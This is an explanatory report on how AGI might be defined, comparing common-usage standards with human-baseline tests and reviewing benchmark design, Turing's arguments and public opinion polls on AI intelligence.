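# Defining AGI by what most people would call AGI, and how many people would pass the tests set for AI

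## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad, human-like ability across many kinds of task, unlike a program that only plays chess or only predicts the shapes of proteins. Researchers roughly agree on that, but they disagree about how much ability is enough. Two standards come up repeatedly for deciding whether a system qualifies. Under the usage standard, a system is AGI when most people, or most members of some named group, would call it AGI. Under the other standard, which relies on testing, a system is AGI when it matches a human baseline, the measured performance of a group of people on the same test.

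On a test, "as well as humans do" can mean very different results. ARC Prize (2026), a foundation that builds puzzle tests for AI systems, launched its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with the claim "Humans score 100%." Each puzzle is a small game without instructions, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten or so members of the public who tried it finished every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 games open to everyone, which are easier than the private ones. People solved every game, but the results add up to only 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, about 42 percent.

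Defining AGI by common usage requires deciding whose usage counts, just as setting a baseline requires deciding who takes the test. *agi (disambiguation)*, a jasmi.news newsletter essay on the history of the term, records a friend's remark that we will know AGI when we see it, as a judge once said of obscenity. The remark leaves open who "we" are.

### Why a threshold matters

Checking a forecast that AGI will arrive by a given year requires a definition of AGI. Two forecasters whose dates are decades apart may expect much the same machines and disagree only about what to call AGI. Risk assessment also needs a definition. In the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) note that some researchers use the concept to mark the point at which extreme risks begin. They want definitions exact enough to give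 regulators clear criteria.

Contracts have also depended on the meaning of AGI. *AGI Defined*, an article written when the DeepMind paper was new, pointed out that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft allowed OpenAI to withhold models that attained AGI. According to a report by The Information that jasmi.news relays, the contract at that time set the test at systems able to earn $100 billion in profits, a threshold that involves no comparison with humans. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which would require someone to define success. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that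 year put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

Some researchers consider the search for an AGI threshold a distraction. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that it does not matter whether current models are generally intelligent, because attempts to measure generality do not show what the models are good for. jasmi.news compares the search to arguing over the exact tipping point in climate change while damage mounts unevenly. This view is reasonable for thinking about AI's effects, but it is less useful to people whose forecast or contract already depends on the term "AGI", because they will have to decide what it covers.

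### The main definitions and whom they compare the machine with

Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how self-replicating factories and advanced AI might set off an arms race. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. The comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the thinking, a production planner in one case and a staff officer in another. (Science News dates the term to the middle of the 20th century, but the DeepMind researchers who have traced it find no use before Gubrud's.)

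Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the phrase again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). He proposed it for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The book, published in 2007, described AGI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones, but it didn't compare these systems with people in that description. Morris and colleagues credit Legg and Goertzel with a simpler definition that does make the comparison, in which AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They add that this definition leaves it unclear which tasks and which people are meant.

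OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The charter does not specify which humans, but the natural comparison group is people who do the work for a living, since an employer deciding whether to use a machine for accounting would compare it with an accountant. *AGI Defined* objects that the definition would have fitted the internal combustion engine in the early 1900s, when farming made up 70 percent of the world's work. An engine that needs a driver is not "highly autonomous", but the objection does show that the set of valuable tasks changes as machines take tasks over. According to Science News, AGI once covered anything a person could do, including making coffee or fixing a car, then only what a person could do at a computer, and lately, for some, only the economically valuable part of that.

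DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* replaced the single threshold with a scale. An "emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled human. A "competent" one performs at least at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and the expert and virtuoso levels require the 90th and 99th percentiles. A superhuman system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues think the competent level best fits many earlier ideas of AGI, while OpenAI's wording is closer to the virtuoso level. For each task, they count only adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction makes little difference for common skills but a large one for rare skills. If one adult in fifty could write software, a system at the median of that group would do better than half of the programmers and all of the non-programmers,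 or 99 percent of adults.

Morris and colleagues also do not name the tasks for their scale or say what share of them a system must master. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, rates the framework as only partly specified because of these gaps, since DeepMind gave too little detail on how to get from human percentiles to levels.

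*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI once its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". It explicitly rules out the pooled knowledge and skill of all well-educated adults as the standard, and its stated subject is human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI.

These differences can change whether a system counts as AGI. A system that handled every ordinary mental task as well as a good university graduate, but did each profession's work worse than its practitioners, would be AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues but not under OpenAI's charter. Conversely, a system could meet the charter's definition by outdoing people at most paid work, yet fail Hendrycks and colleagues' definition because it could not retain new information from one week to the next, as a well-educated adult can.

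### What "humans can do" may mean

Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "humans can do these tasks", which may mean that the average person can do them, that most people can, or that experts can. It may also mean that someone can do each task, though not necessarily the same person each time, or that one person can do them all.

A group's average score can be a pass even when most of its members fail. Suppose ten people take a test with a pass mark of 70, the lowest score that counts as a pass. Four people score 100 and six score 50. The average is exactly 70, so "the average human" passes, but six of the ten people fail. The human pass rate, the share of the group that reaches the pass mark, is 40 percent.

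The gap grows when a test has several parts and different people succeed at different ones. Here are three people and three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | solved | solved | failed | 2 of 3 |
| Ben | solved | failed | solved | 2 of 3 |
| Carla | failed | solved | solved | 2 of 3 |
| People who solved it | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | |

The group looks very capable in the table's columns, which show results by task. Two of the three people solved each task, so the test is "100 percent solvable by humans", and most people can do each task. The rows show that each person solved two tasks and nobody solved all three, for an average score of 67 percent. The human pass rate is 100 percent if the pass mark is two tasks and zero if it is three. A machine that solved two tasks would equal every person in the table, but anyone who took "humans score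 100 percent" as the baseline would report it as a third short of human level.

The result under the expert reading depends on who counts as an expert. Suppose each person trained for the two tasks they solved. If the comparison group for each task includes only people trained for it, as in DeepMind's rule, then everyone in each group succeeds. To match these groups on all three tasks, a machine would have to solve all three, which none of the three people did. Morris and colleagues require most tasks rather than all, on the grounds that individual humans are generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven too.

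If Ana and Ben instead solved every task and Carla solved none, the bottom row of the table would still show two solvers for each task, but two of the three people would now pass the whole test. The number of solvers per task therefore cannot show how many people would pass. Working that out requires each person's results across the tasks, which a published benchmark may not include.

This report uses "panel solvability" for the claim that at least one or two members of a group solved each task. Panel solvability is useful to test designers because a puzzle nobody solves may simply be broken. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of an earlier set of ARC puzzles, found that at least one person had solved 98.8 percent of them, and took this as evidence that human intelligence can in principle do what the puzzles require. But panel solvability is a poor guide to what the typical person can do. If a fraction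 *p* of people can do a task and ten people drawn at random try it, the chance that at least two succeed is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ − 10*p*(1 − *p*)⁹. For a task that only one person in five can do, that chance is about 62 percent, so a rule requiring two solvers in ten will let through many tasks that four in five people would fail.

The opposite extreme is a conjunctive test, which requires the pass mark in each of several abilities, so a strong area cannot make up for a weak one. Ana, Ben and Carla in the first table all fail this test.

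### Baselines, percentiles and the software around the model

A human baseline always comes from particular people, though a chart may label them only as "humans". The group they are meant to represent is the reference population, which test designers choose to suit the test's purpose. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a high-school degree in the United States. They want a broad sample that also captures abilities people develop fully only in adulthood and usually sharpen through schooling. ARC Prize drew its players from the general public at a testing centre in San Francisco and did not control for any one demographic.

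The designer must also decide which statistic of the group becomes the baseline, such as the mean, median or best score. ARC Prize, which counts how many moves a player needs, first used the second-best player and then switched to the median. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ranking for a level includes only the participants who completed it, so the median reflects a more able group than it would if everyone who tried were included.

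A score's percentile is the percentage of people in the reference population whose scores it exceeds, not the percentage of questions answered correctly. Answering 60% of questions correctly might put someone at the 95th percentile on a very hard mathematics paper but at the 5th on a driving theory test. The same answers can also give different percentiles in different reference populations. The hypothetical programming system above is at the 50th percentile of programmers and the 99th percentile of adults.

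The comparison must also specify whether the machine being tested is a language model alone or a model with the software around it. A language model alone only turns input into output. The surrounding software, called a harness, gives it the task, stores its memory and carries out its actions, so the score belongs to the combination. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, scored 0.0 percent on a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game without a harness and 97.1 percent with one that researchers at Duke University had built. On another game, it scored zero with and without the harness. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

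The same choice arises for the human participants. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to work under the same instructions and with the same access to tools. Morris and colleagues think the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the driver it would replace.

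## Whether common usage can settle what counts as AGI

Decades before the term AGI existed, the mathematician Alan Turing considered and rejected a version of the usage standard. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts from the question "Can machines think?" Turing called it dangerous to answer this by defining "machine" and "think" by their normal use. If common use fixes what the words mean, he reasoned, then both the meaning of the question and its answer must come from a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He did not say why, but he probably expected readers to agree at once that counting opinions is no way to find out what a machine can do.

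Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He suggested using many interrogators and compiling statistics on their guesses. This would be a kind of survey, but unlike the answers to a Gallup poll on whether machines think, each guess could be checked regardless of what the other interrogators thought.

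Later in the same paper, Turing called the original question too meaningless to discuss, but predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed enough that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This is consistent with his earlier objection to a poll, because the prediction is about how people talk. A poll can measure that well, even though it is a poor way to find out whether machines think. Turing also didn't predict that most people would agree that machines think. Educated opinion is narrower than public opinion, and a phrase can go unchallenged in conversation even if many people would reject it when a pollster asked them directly.

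In the BBC radio debate *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), Turing said he did not see that they needed to agree on a definition of thinking.

### The case for asking people anyway

Words get their meanings from the people who use them. A researcher who used "AGI" to mean a program for sorting mail would be misusing the term, even if he defined it carefully. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd relied on common usage to argue in early 2026 that nobody had built AGI yet. He allowed that anyone may call a current model AGI, but said that doing so is confusing because people most often use the term for AI that is more capable than skilled humans at most cognitive tasks.

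An agreed technical definition could override common usage, as the scientific definition of a metre overrides anyone's idea of a long stride. AGI has no such definition. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a survey of the technical literature two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The paper also took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against the main types of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on a profile of mental abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not. (One person did all the scoring, so others might score some cases differently.)

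*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level intelligence", which doesn't specify which people or which tasks, can only be a sociological comparison, not a theoretical definition. The paper means this as a criticism, but a supporter of the usage standard could accept the description and reply that surveys are the way to answer sociological questions. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite lesson from the same disagreement. They ask whether humans are truly general themselves, and call AGI a flawed concept for describing where AI is going.

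Recognizing a system as AGI can also have consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI revised in October 2025. The agreement gave Microsoft the right to use OpenAI's technology first in products until OpenAI declared AGI, and it required a panel of experts to verify any declaration. The panel's verdict would therefore change what the two companies may do, even if the model had not changed. Earlier that year, the newsletter AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* had argued that a company's declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event" and has no implications for businesses or policymakers. This is right about the technology, since a declaration doesn't change what a system can do, but the agreement is an exception for at least two businesses.

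Still, a belief can have consequences without being correct. A rumour that a bank is insolvent can lead depositors to withdraw their money even if the bank was solvent. Because it matters whether people recognize a system as AGI, there is good reason to keep track of what they call AGI. That doesn't show that common usage should decide what counts as AGI.

### Vague edges

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the boundary of AGI with that of the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. People can argue about whether Santa Cruz belongs to the Bay Area, but Oakland clearly does and Los Angeles clearly doesn't. Someone who drives from Los Angeles to Oakland must enter the region somewhere, even if people can't agree where. So a vague boundary does not make a word useless. A standard based on common usage can class systems as AGI, not AGI or borderline, without settling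 the borderline cases.

Common usage is a weaker guide when people need to decide borderline cases. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She argues that the term was useful when no existing system came close to any of them, but that by 2026 the best systems met some people's definitions and fell well short of others'. Serious people had announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. Toner would replace the term with specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research.

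The driving comparison also treats progress in AI as movement along a single road. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the idea that AI moves along one scale from less to more intelligent. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. If they are right, two people who disagree about whether a system is AGI may be looking at different abilities rather than drawing the line at different points on the same scale.

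A poll can hide disagreement about what AGI means. Suppose that of 100 respondents, 40 care mainly about whether a system can discuss any subject, 35 about whether it can hold down a job for months, and 25 about whether it remembers what it learns. A system that can only converse gets 40 votes. After an upgrade to its memory, it gets 65. Most respondents now call it AGI, though no single idea of AGI has majority support and nobody has changed their mind about what the word means. Pollsters could detect this by asking respondents for their reasons. They would then have to decide whether a majority made up of people with different ideas of AGI is enough to settle what counts as AGI.

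### Standards that move

The Scientific American article opens with a friend of its author, who suggested that most people in 1995 would call current AI's intelligence humanlike, or perhaps superhuman. The same system could then pass by 1995 usage and fail by 2026 usage. Nobody can go back and poll them, and they could not have called anything AGI, because the term did not appear until Gubrud's paper in 1997.

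The friend's claim, though, reflects an old pattern called the AI effect, in which people stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2022) recounts Turing's remark in the 1952 broadcast that people who see a machine do something clever find its method "really rather base" and say they wouldn't call it thinking. In a 1948 report, Turing had suggested that this happens because people are seldom tempted to see intelligence in something whose behaviour they can explain and predict.

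Later cases fit his remark. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute force and did not understand the game. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI research and then became ordinary engineering. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that people who understand how a system works often see it as just computation. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb the successes of AI, leaving AI researchers with the problems they haven't solved. The best-known version of this idea is a saying attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

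People may do this to keep a special place for humans, an explanation Scientific American draws from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. But some of the shift may come from learning. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to guess that anything able to beat the world chess champion could also do much else, as human champions can. Deep Blue beat the champion but could not do much else. Anyone who then stopped treating chess as evidence of general ability had learned something about chess, and could still mean the same thing by "intelligence".

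Standards can also fall. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, George Musser wrote in September 2026 that the field used to redraw the boundary between humans and machines to keep them apart, whereas the leading AI companies have been trying to erase it. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether the machine is conscious.

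The natural remedy is to fix the date at which usage counts. For a contract, the obvious choice is the date the parties signed it. A forecaster can describe a future system and ask people now whether they would call it AGI. If a system matching the description arrives in ten years, their answers will already be on record, and later changes in usage can't affect them. The description is hard to write, because people may not foresee which abilities a system will lack. Someone in 1995 who heard that a machine had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics Olympiad would probably not have thought to ask whether it could organise a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Todd listed that task among the things that AI still did worse than almost all humans in early 2026.

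### Judging without having looked

Most people don't use the term "AGI", so there is no usage to record. According to Todd, only 10 percent of the public know what the letters stand for, compared with 70 percent of people at the biggest AI conference. Those who don't know can still answer a pollster, but they have to make up a meaning on the spot. Few of them will have tested a leading system carefully.

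People often use a word without being able to identify the thing it refers to. Most people who own a gold ring could not tell gold from a good imitation, but they still mean gold when they say "gold", because they would defer to someone who can test it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. If "AGI" works the same way, the public's opinion of what counts as AGI matters less than the opinion of the specialists the public would defer to.

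Deferring to jewellers works because they agree on what they are testing for. After OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026 and said that AGI might have arrived or be close, Musser interviewed three specialists, who applied different criteria. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came with the first large language models, because a system that has mastered language can take on an open-ended range of requests. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, says that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the entire internet. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

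Further testing might not settle disagreements about whether a system is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes a 2023 argument that followed a research team's report of "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Researchers largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI.

jasmi.news traces the vocabulary of the AI debate to about 50 people in a mostly Bay Area subculture. Even if the real number is larger, deferring to these specialists would mean adopting the usage of a small community with unusual views. Some specialists also work for companies that gain or lose money depending on what counts as AGI.

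Deferring to specialists makes more sense for part of the question. They know better than the public what a system can do, where it fails and whether a demonstration is typical, but they have no similar authority over how much ability deserves the name AGI. A panel of ordinary people could hear the specialists' evidence, use the system themselves and then vote. They would need the evidence because use alone can mislead. In the 1960s, many early users of ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, reportedly believed that it understood them. Turing wrote that playing chess against a person mechanically following written rules felt like competing against something alive.

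### Whether a majority could be wrong

If a system is AGI whenever most people call it AGI, then most people can't be wrong about it. This is nearly true of some words, such as "funny". A joke that would never amuse anybody is not funny, whatever its author believes. Philosophers call "funny" response-dependent, because whether it applies depends on how people respond. "Poisonous" doesn't work this way, since death cap mushrooms will still kill people even if a whole village agrees that they are safe to eat.

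An audience can be wrong even about what is funny, since a good joke will fail if the listeners are exhausted or don't speak the language. Theories of response-dependence therefore specify normal observers and normal conditions. Proudfoot's paper gives the basic formula for intelligence as follows: something is intelligent if and only if it would appear intelligent to normal observers in normal conditions.

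Proudfoot argues that Turing held a view of this kind. In his 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. On her reading, the imitation game specifies the formula's normal observer and normal conditions. The observer is an average interrogator with no expertise in machines, and the conditions are a conversation on any subject, with the machine hidden and a human competing against it. She changes "if and only if" to "if" because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail the game. *The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, lists two rival readings. On one, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks, and on the other, success in the game is evidence that the machine reproduces the relevant features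 of a human brain.

Shlomo Danziger's interpretation is closer to the usage standard. He holds that, for Turing, a machine would count as intelligent once society saw it as intelligent. Proudfoot replies that Turing called the Gallup poll absurd and expected people to refuse the word "thinking" to successful machines, so he could hardly have let society decide. Her reply is convincing about Turing, but it doesn't settle whether "AGI" is more like "funny", which depends on how people react, or "poisonous", which people can get wrong.

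A poll could reasonably help to set the threshold for AGI, but it could not show that a particular system had reached it. Much of what people want to know when they ask about AGI, such as whether a system can do a company's accounts unaided for a year, does not depend on what anyone calls the system. People do have to choose how much ability to require, and the word "poisonous" involves a similar choice. Almost anything is harmful in a large enough dose, so somebody has to decide how small a harmful dose must be for a substance to count as a poison. After that, opinion has no effect on which mushrooms qualify. Turing objected to using a survey to settle both the meaning of a question and its answer, but using one to settle only the meaning is much easier to defend.

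In practice, respondents may not keep the two apart, because calling something intelligent also expresses approval. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's view that some terms both describe and appraise, so competent speakers keep arguing about them whatever the evidence. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) similarly says that the term "AI" carries considerable evaluative weight. A respondent who says that a system isn't AGI may be withholding approval, and better test results may not change that.

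### What a usage standard has to specify

"Most people would call it AGI" is too incomplete to apply as it stands. Anyone who wants to use it has to settle six things before the poll. The entries in the middle column are only examples.

| To be settled | Example | Risk if left open |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,000 adults chosen at random in one country | The public, employers and AI researchers may give different majorities |
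| Date | March 2027 | A later poll may apply a different standard to the same system |
| System | One version of a model, with its harness | Respondents may have different products in mind |
| Exposure | Ten hours of use and a briefing on known failures | Answers may reflect news coverage or a good demonstration |
| Wording | A short explanation of the term, then one question | People who don't know the term will invent a meaning |
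| Majority | Two-thirds of everyone asked | Each side can choose the count that suits it |

The wording is the hardest part to get right. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes "human-like" intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from "human-level" intelligence, which achieves comparable results. A respondent could easily think a system has the second but not the first, so the explanation has to make clear which one the question is about. But a full definition would defeat the purpose, because respondents would then be judging whether the system fits the pollster's definition, which a test could determine better. It would be safer to describe several imaginary systems, ask respondents which ones deserve to be called AGI, and have testers determine which description a real system fits.

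A poll would also need a rule for what counts as a majority. If 45 percent say yes, 30 percent say no and 25 percent don't know, supporters can claim 60 percent of people with an opinion, while opponents can point out that most people did not say yes. In a random sample of 1,000, the margin of error near an even split is about three percentage points either way, so a result of 52 percent doesn't show that most of the population agrees. Requiring two-thirds avoids such near ties but delays the verdict, which benefits some parties more than others. For example, if the Microsoft agreement of October 2025 had relied on a poll, a higher threshold would have given Microsoft longer to use OpenAI's models first.

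## What polls, expert panels and company statements show

Pollsters have seldom asked the public directly whether AGI exists. They usually ask whether AI thinks better than people do, whether it will overtake them, or when a specific kind of AI will arrive. The answers roughly show how the public rates current AI, but inferring whether people think AGI exists takes some interpretation.

### Better than the average person, or only as good

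Between 16 and 20 July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 adult US citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. Thirty-three percent said better, 25 percent said about the same and 29 percent said worse. The other 13 percent chose none of these answers. YouGov drew the sample from people who had signed up to take its surveys, weighted the results to match the adult citizen population, and reported a margin of error of about four percentage points.

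Whether these answers contain a majority depends on how one adds them up:

| Claim | Share of everyone asked | Share of those who made a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI thinks better than the average person | 33% | 38% |
| AI thinks at least as well | 58% | 67% |
| AI thinks no better | 54% | 62% |
| AI thinks worse | 29% | 33% |

Because people who answered "about the same" count towards both "at least as well" and "no better", a newspaper could correctly report either that most Americans think AI does at least as well as the average person or that most think it does no better. Definitions of AGI also differ on whether matching people is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system to be at least as able as a well-educated adult, while OpenAI's charter requires it to outperform humans. When the comparison is with the average person, a majority say AI does at least as well and a third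 say it does better. Neither share would meet a threshold of two-thirds of everyone asked.

YouGov asked only about thinking, so even the 58 percent can't be counted as saying that AGI exists. Someone may believe that AI reasons as well as the average person and still not call it AGI, perhaps because it can't be left in charge of a project for six months.

YouGov also asked respondents to compare AI's thinking with that of people other than the average person. The figures below are the percentage who said AI thinks better minus the percentage who said it thinks worse.

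| Compared with | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The average toddler | +45 |
| The average elementary school student | +40 |
| The average high school student | +27 |
| The average person | +4 |
| The average computer programmer | +2 |
| The average college professor | +1 |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist | −4 |

The order is sensible, but the gaps are odd. The average person and the average professor are only three points apart, which is within the margin of error, even though test designers treat them as very different reference populations. The drop from high school students to the average person is 23 points, although many high school students are nearly adults. Respondents were probably not comparing AI with these groups on a single scale of ability.

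Some of the answers also seem to reflect what respondents think of the people AI is compared with. Americans put AI ahead of Democrats by 13 points and ahead of Republicans by 15, but ahead of the average person by only 4. Supporters of the two parties make up nearly two-thirds of the weighted sample, so the average person is unlikely to think that much better than both groups. YouGov explains that people in each party mark down the other party's intelligence more than they mark up their own. The answers about politicians show the same effect. Fifty-two percent said AI is better at thinking than Donald Trump and 19 percent said it is worse, while for Barack Obama the figures were 37 and 27. A majority can therefore rate AI above the sitting president at thinking without having much of an opinion about AI.

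When the question compared AI with "you", respondents who said AI thinks better outnumbered those who said it thinks worse.

Answers also varied with the kind of thinking involved. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44 percent said AI is better than humans and 18 percent said it is worse. On complex reasoning, 33 percent said better and 28 percent said worse, while on creativity, 25 percent said better and 37 percent said worse. A test of general knowledge would therefore cover something the public thinks AI does well, but many people would say current AI doesn't meet a definition that requires original work. In a separate YouGov (2026) poll of 1,099 US citizens that ended on 2 April 2026, 38 percent trusted AI at least a fair amount to create original ideas and 52 percent trusted it little or not at all.

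People who say they use AI a lot were more likely to call it better than humans on all three kinds of question. They may have learned from experience what it can do, or may use it a lot because they already thought highly of it. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way, a sample with more heavy users would rate AI more highly.

### Asking about AGI by name

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked about AGI by name. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes a wave of 1,099 US adults surveyed between May and July 2023. The survey asked how many years away the first AGI was, and asked the same about human-level AI and superintelligence. Respondents could enter a number, say that it had already happened, or say that it never would. Some said that AGI already existed. Excluding "never" answers,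 the median forecast was two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

This order makes little sense under most researchers' definitions, since AGI either means human-level AI or comes close to it. The Sentience Institute, which runs the survey, did not define any of the three terms because it wanted to record the public's own understanding as a baseline for later surveys. It interprets the result as meaning that people expect AI to become general first and reach human level shortly afterwards. But many respondents may have taken "artificial general intelligence" to mean AI in general. Anyone who read it that way in the year after ChatGPT's release would have said that it had arrived or was about to. The medians can't show which meaning respondents had in mind.

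Forecasters who work from written criteria also give very different dates for different versions of AGI. According to the Sentience Institute, in December 2023 the forecasting site Metaculus put AGI in August 2032 but a weaker version in 2026. The public's two-year guess was close to the forecast for the weaker version. That could be a coincidence, or ordinary people may have had a less demanding version of AGI in mind.

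The answer options matter as well as the definition. AIMS did define sentience, as the capacity for positive and negative experiences such as happiness and suffering. In 2023, 18.8 percent of respondents said that some existing AI was sentient, 42.2 percent said none was, and 39.0 percent were not sure. Asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 23.8 percent said it never could and 38.0 percent were not sure. Only 10.0 percent said sentient AI would never come when they were asked how many years away it was and had no "not sure" option. Anthis and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, partly because of the missing option. A poll on AGI would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because fewer people know the term.

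An earlier American survey, GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, did define its term. It asked the public how likely it was that high-level machine intelligence would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years, and told them this meant machines that outdo "the median human (today)" at nearly every task that currently has economic value. This definition specifies which people the machines are compared with and at what date, which AIMS left open. It also sets a lower bar than it may seem to, because the median human has never been trained to do most paid tasks. A machine could read X-rays better than the median human and still not be good enough for a hospital to use.

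Pollsters can also define AGI so broadly that no person would qualify. YouGov, in its report on a December 2023 poll of Britons, defines AGI as an AI that can do any intellectual task that a person or an animal can. Taken literally, this covers everything anyone can do intellectually, from proving theorems to interpreting between Finnish and Korean. In the poll, 43 percent of Britons thought human-level AI would make society worse, and 26 percent thought it would make society better. People can evidently have a view on whether they want human-level AI without deciding what would count as it.

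Respondents may not be thinking of the same technology. In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked US adults what kind of technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent, while 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction and 7 percent mentioned images and videos. On 7 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans what "LLM" stands for, and 34 percent correctly identified it as "large language model". Among people who use AI every day, the figure was only 41 percent, so even regular use does not bring much familiarity with the vocabulary.

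### Whether public opinion is moving

In March 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,132 US citizens how likely AI was eventually to become more intelligent than people. Thirteen percent answered that it already was, and another 47 percent thought it very or somewhat likely. In the same poll, 31 percent said they had never used AI tools. Sixteen months later, 33 percent said that AI thinks better than the average person. Opinion may well have shifted a lot, but the two questions were different. The March question asked mainly about the future, and "people" could mean the best human thinkers or humanity as a whole, which is harder to beat than the average person.

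An older YouGov poll in Britain is another reason for caution. It found that 21 percent of people thought robots had already overtaken human intelligence, and 38 percent thought they would in time. Among young people, 26 percent thought it had already happened, compared with 18 percent of those over 55. The overall figure of 21 percent is higher than the one in the 2025 American poll, even though machines became more capable between the two. The polls differ in country and wording, but this suggests that such answers don't track what machines can do.

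Answers within a single poll can be hard to reconcile too. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, and 64 percent thought it likely that AI would be able to perform any intellectual task a human can. These add up to 125 percent, so at least a quarter of respondents must have called both likely. They need not have contradicted themselves, since a machine could match people at every task without surpassing them, and an unsure person may call two incompatible outcomes "somewhat likely". But 63 percent also thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, which is harder to reconcile with AI never surpassing human intelligence.

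Hearing about AI may change people's standards. In *The AI Effect* (2023), by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, participants who read about advances in AI rated traits that seem distinctively human as more essential to being human than other participants did. This fits Turing's suspicion that people change the standard when machines come close to meeting it. But it is only indirect evidence about AGI, because someone could come to value human relationships more after reading about AI and still apply the same test of intelligence. If standards for AGI shift in a similar way, support for calling a system AGI could stay flat while systems improve.

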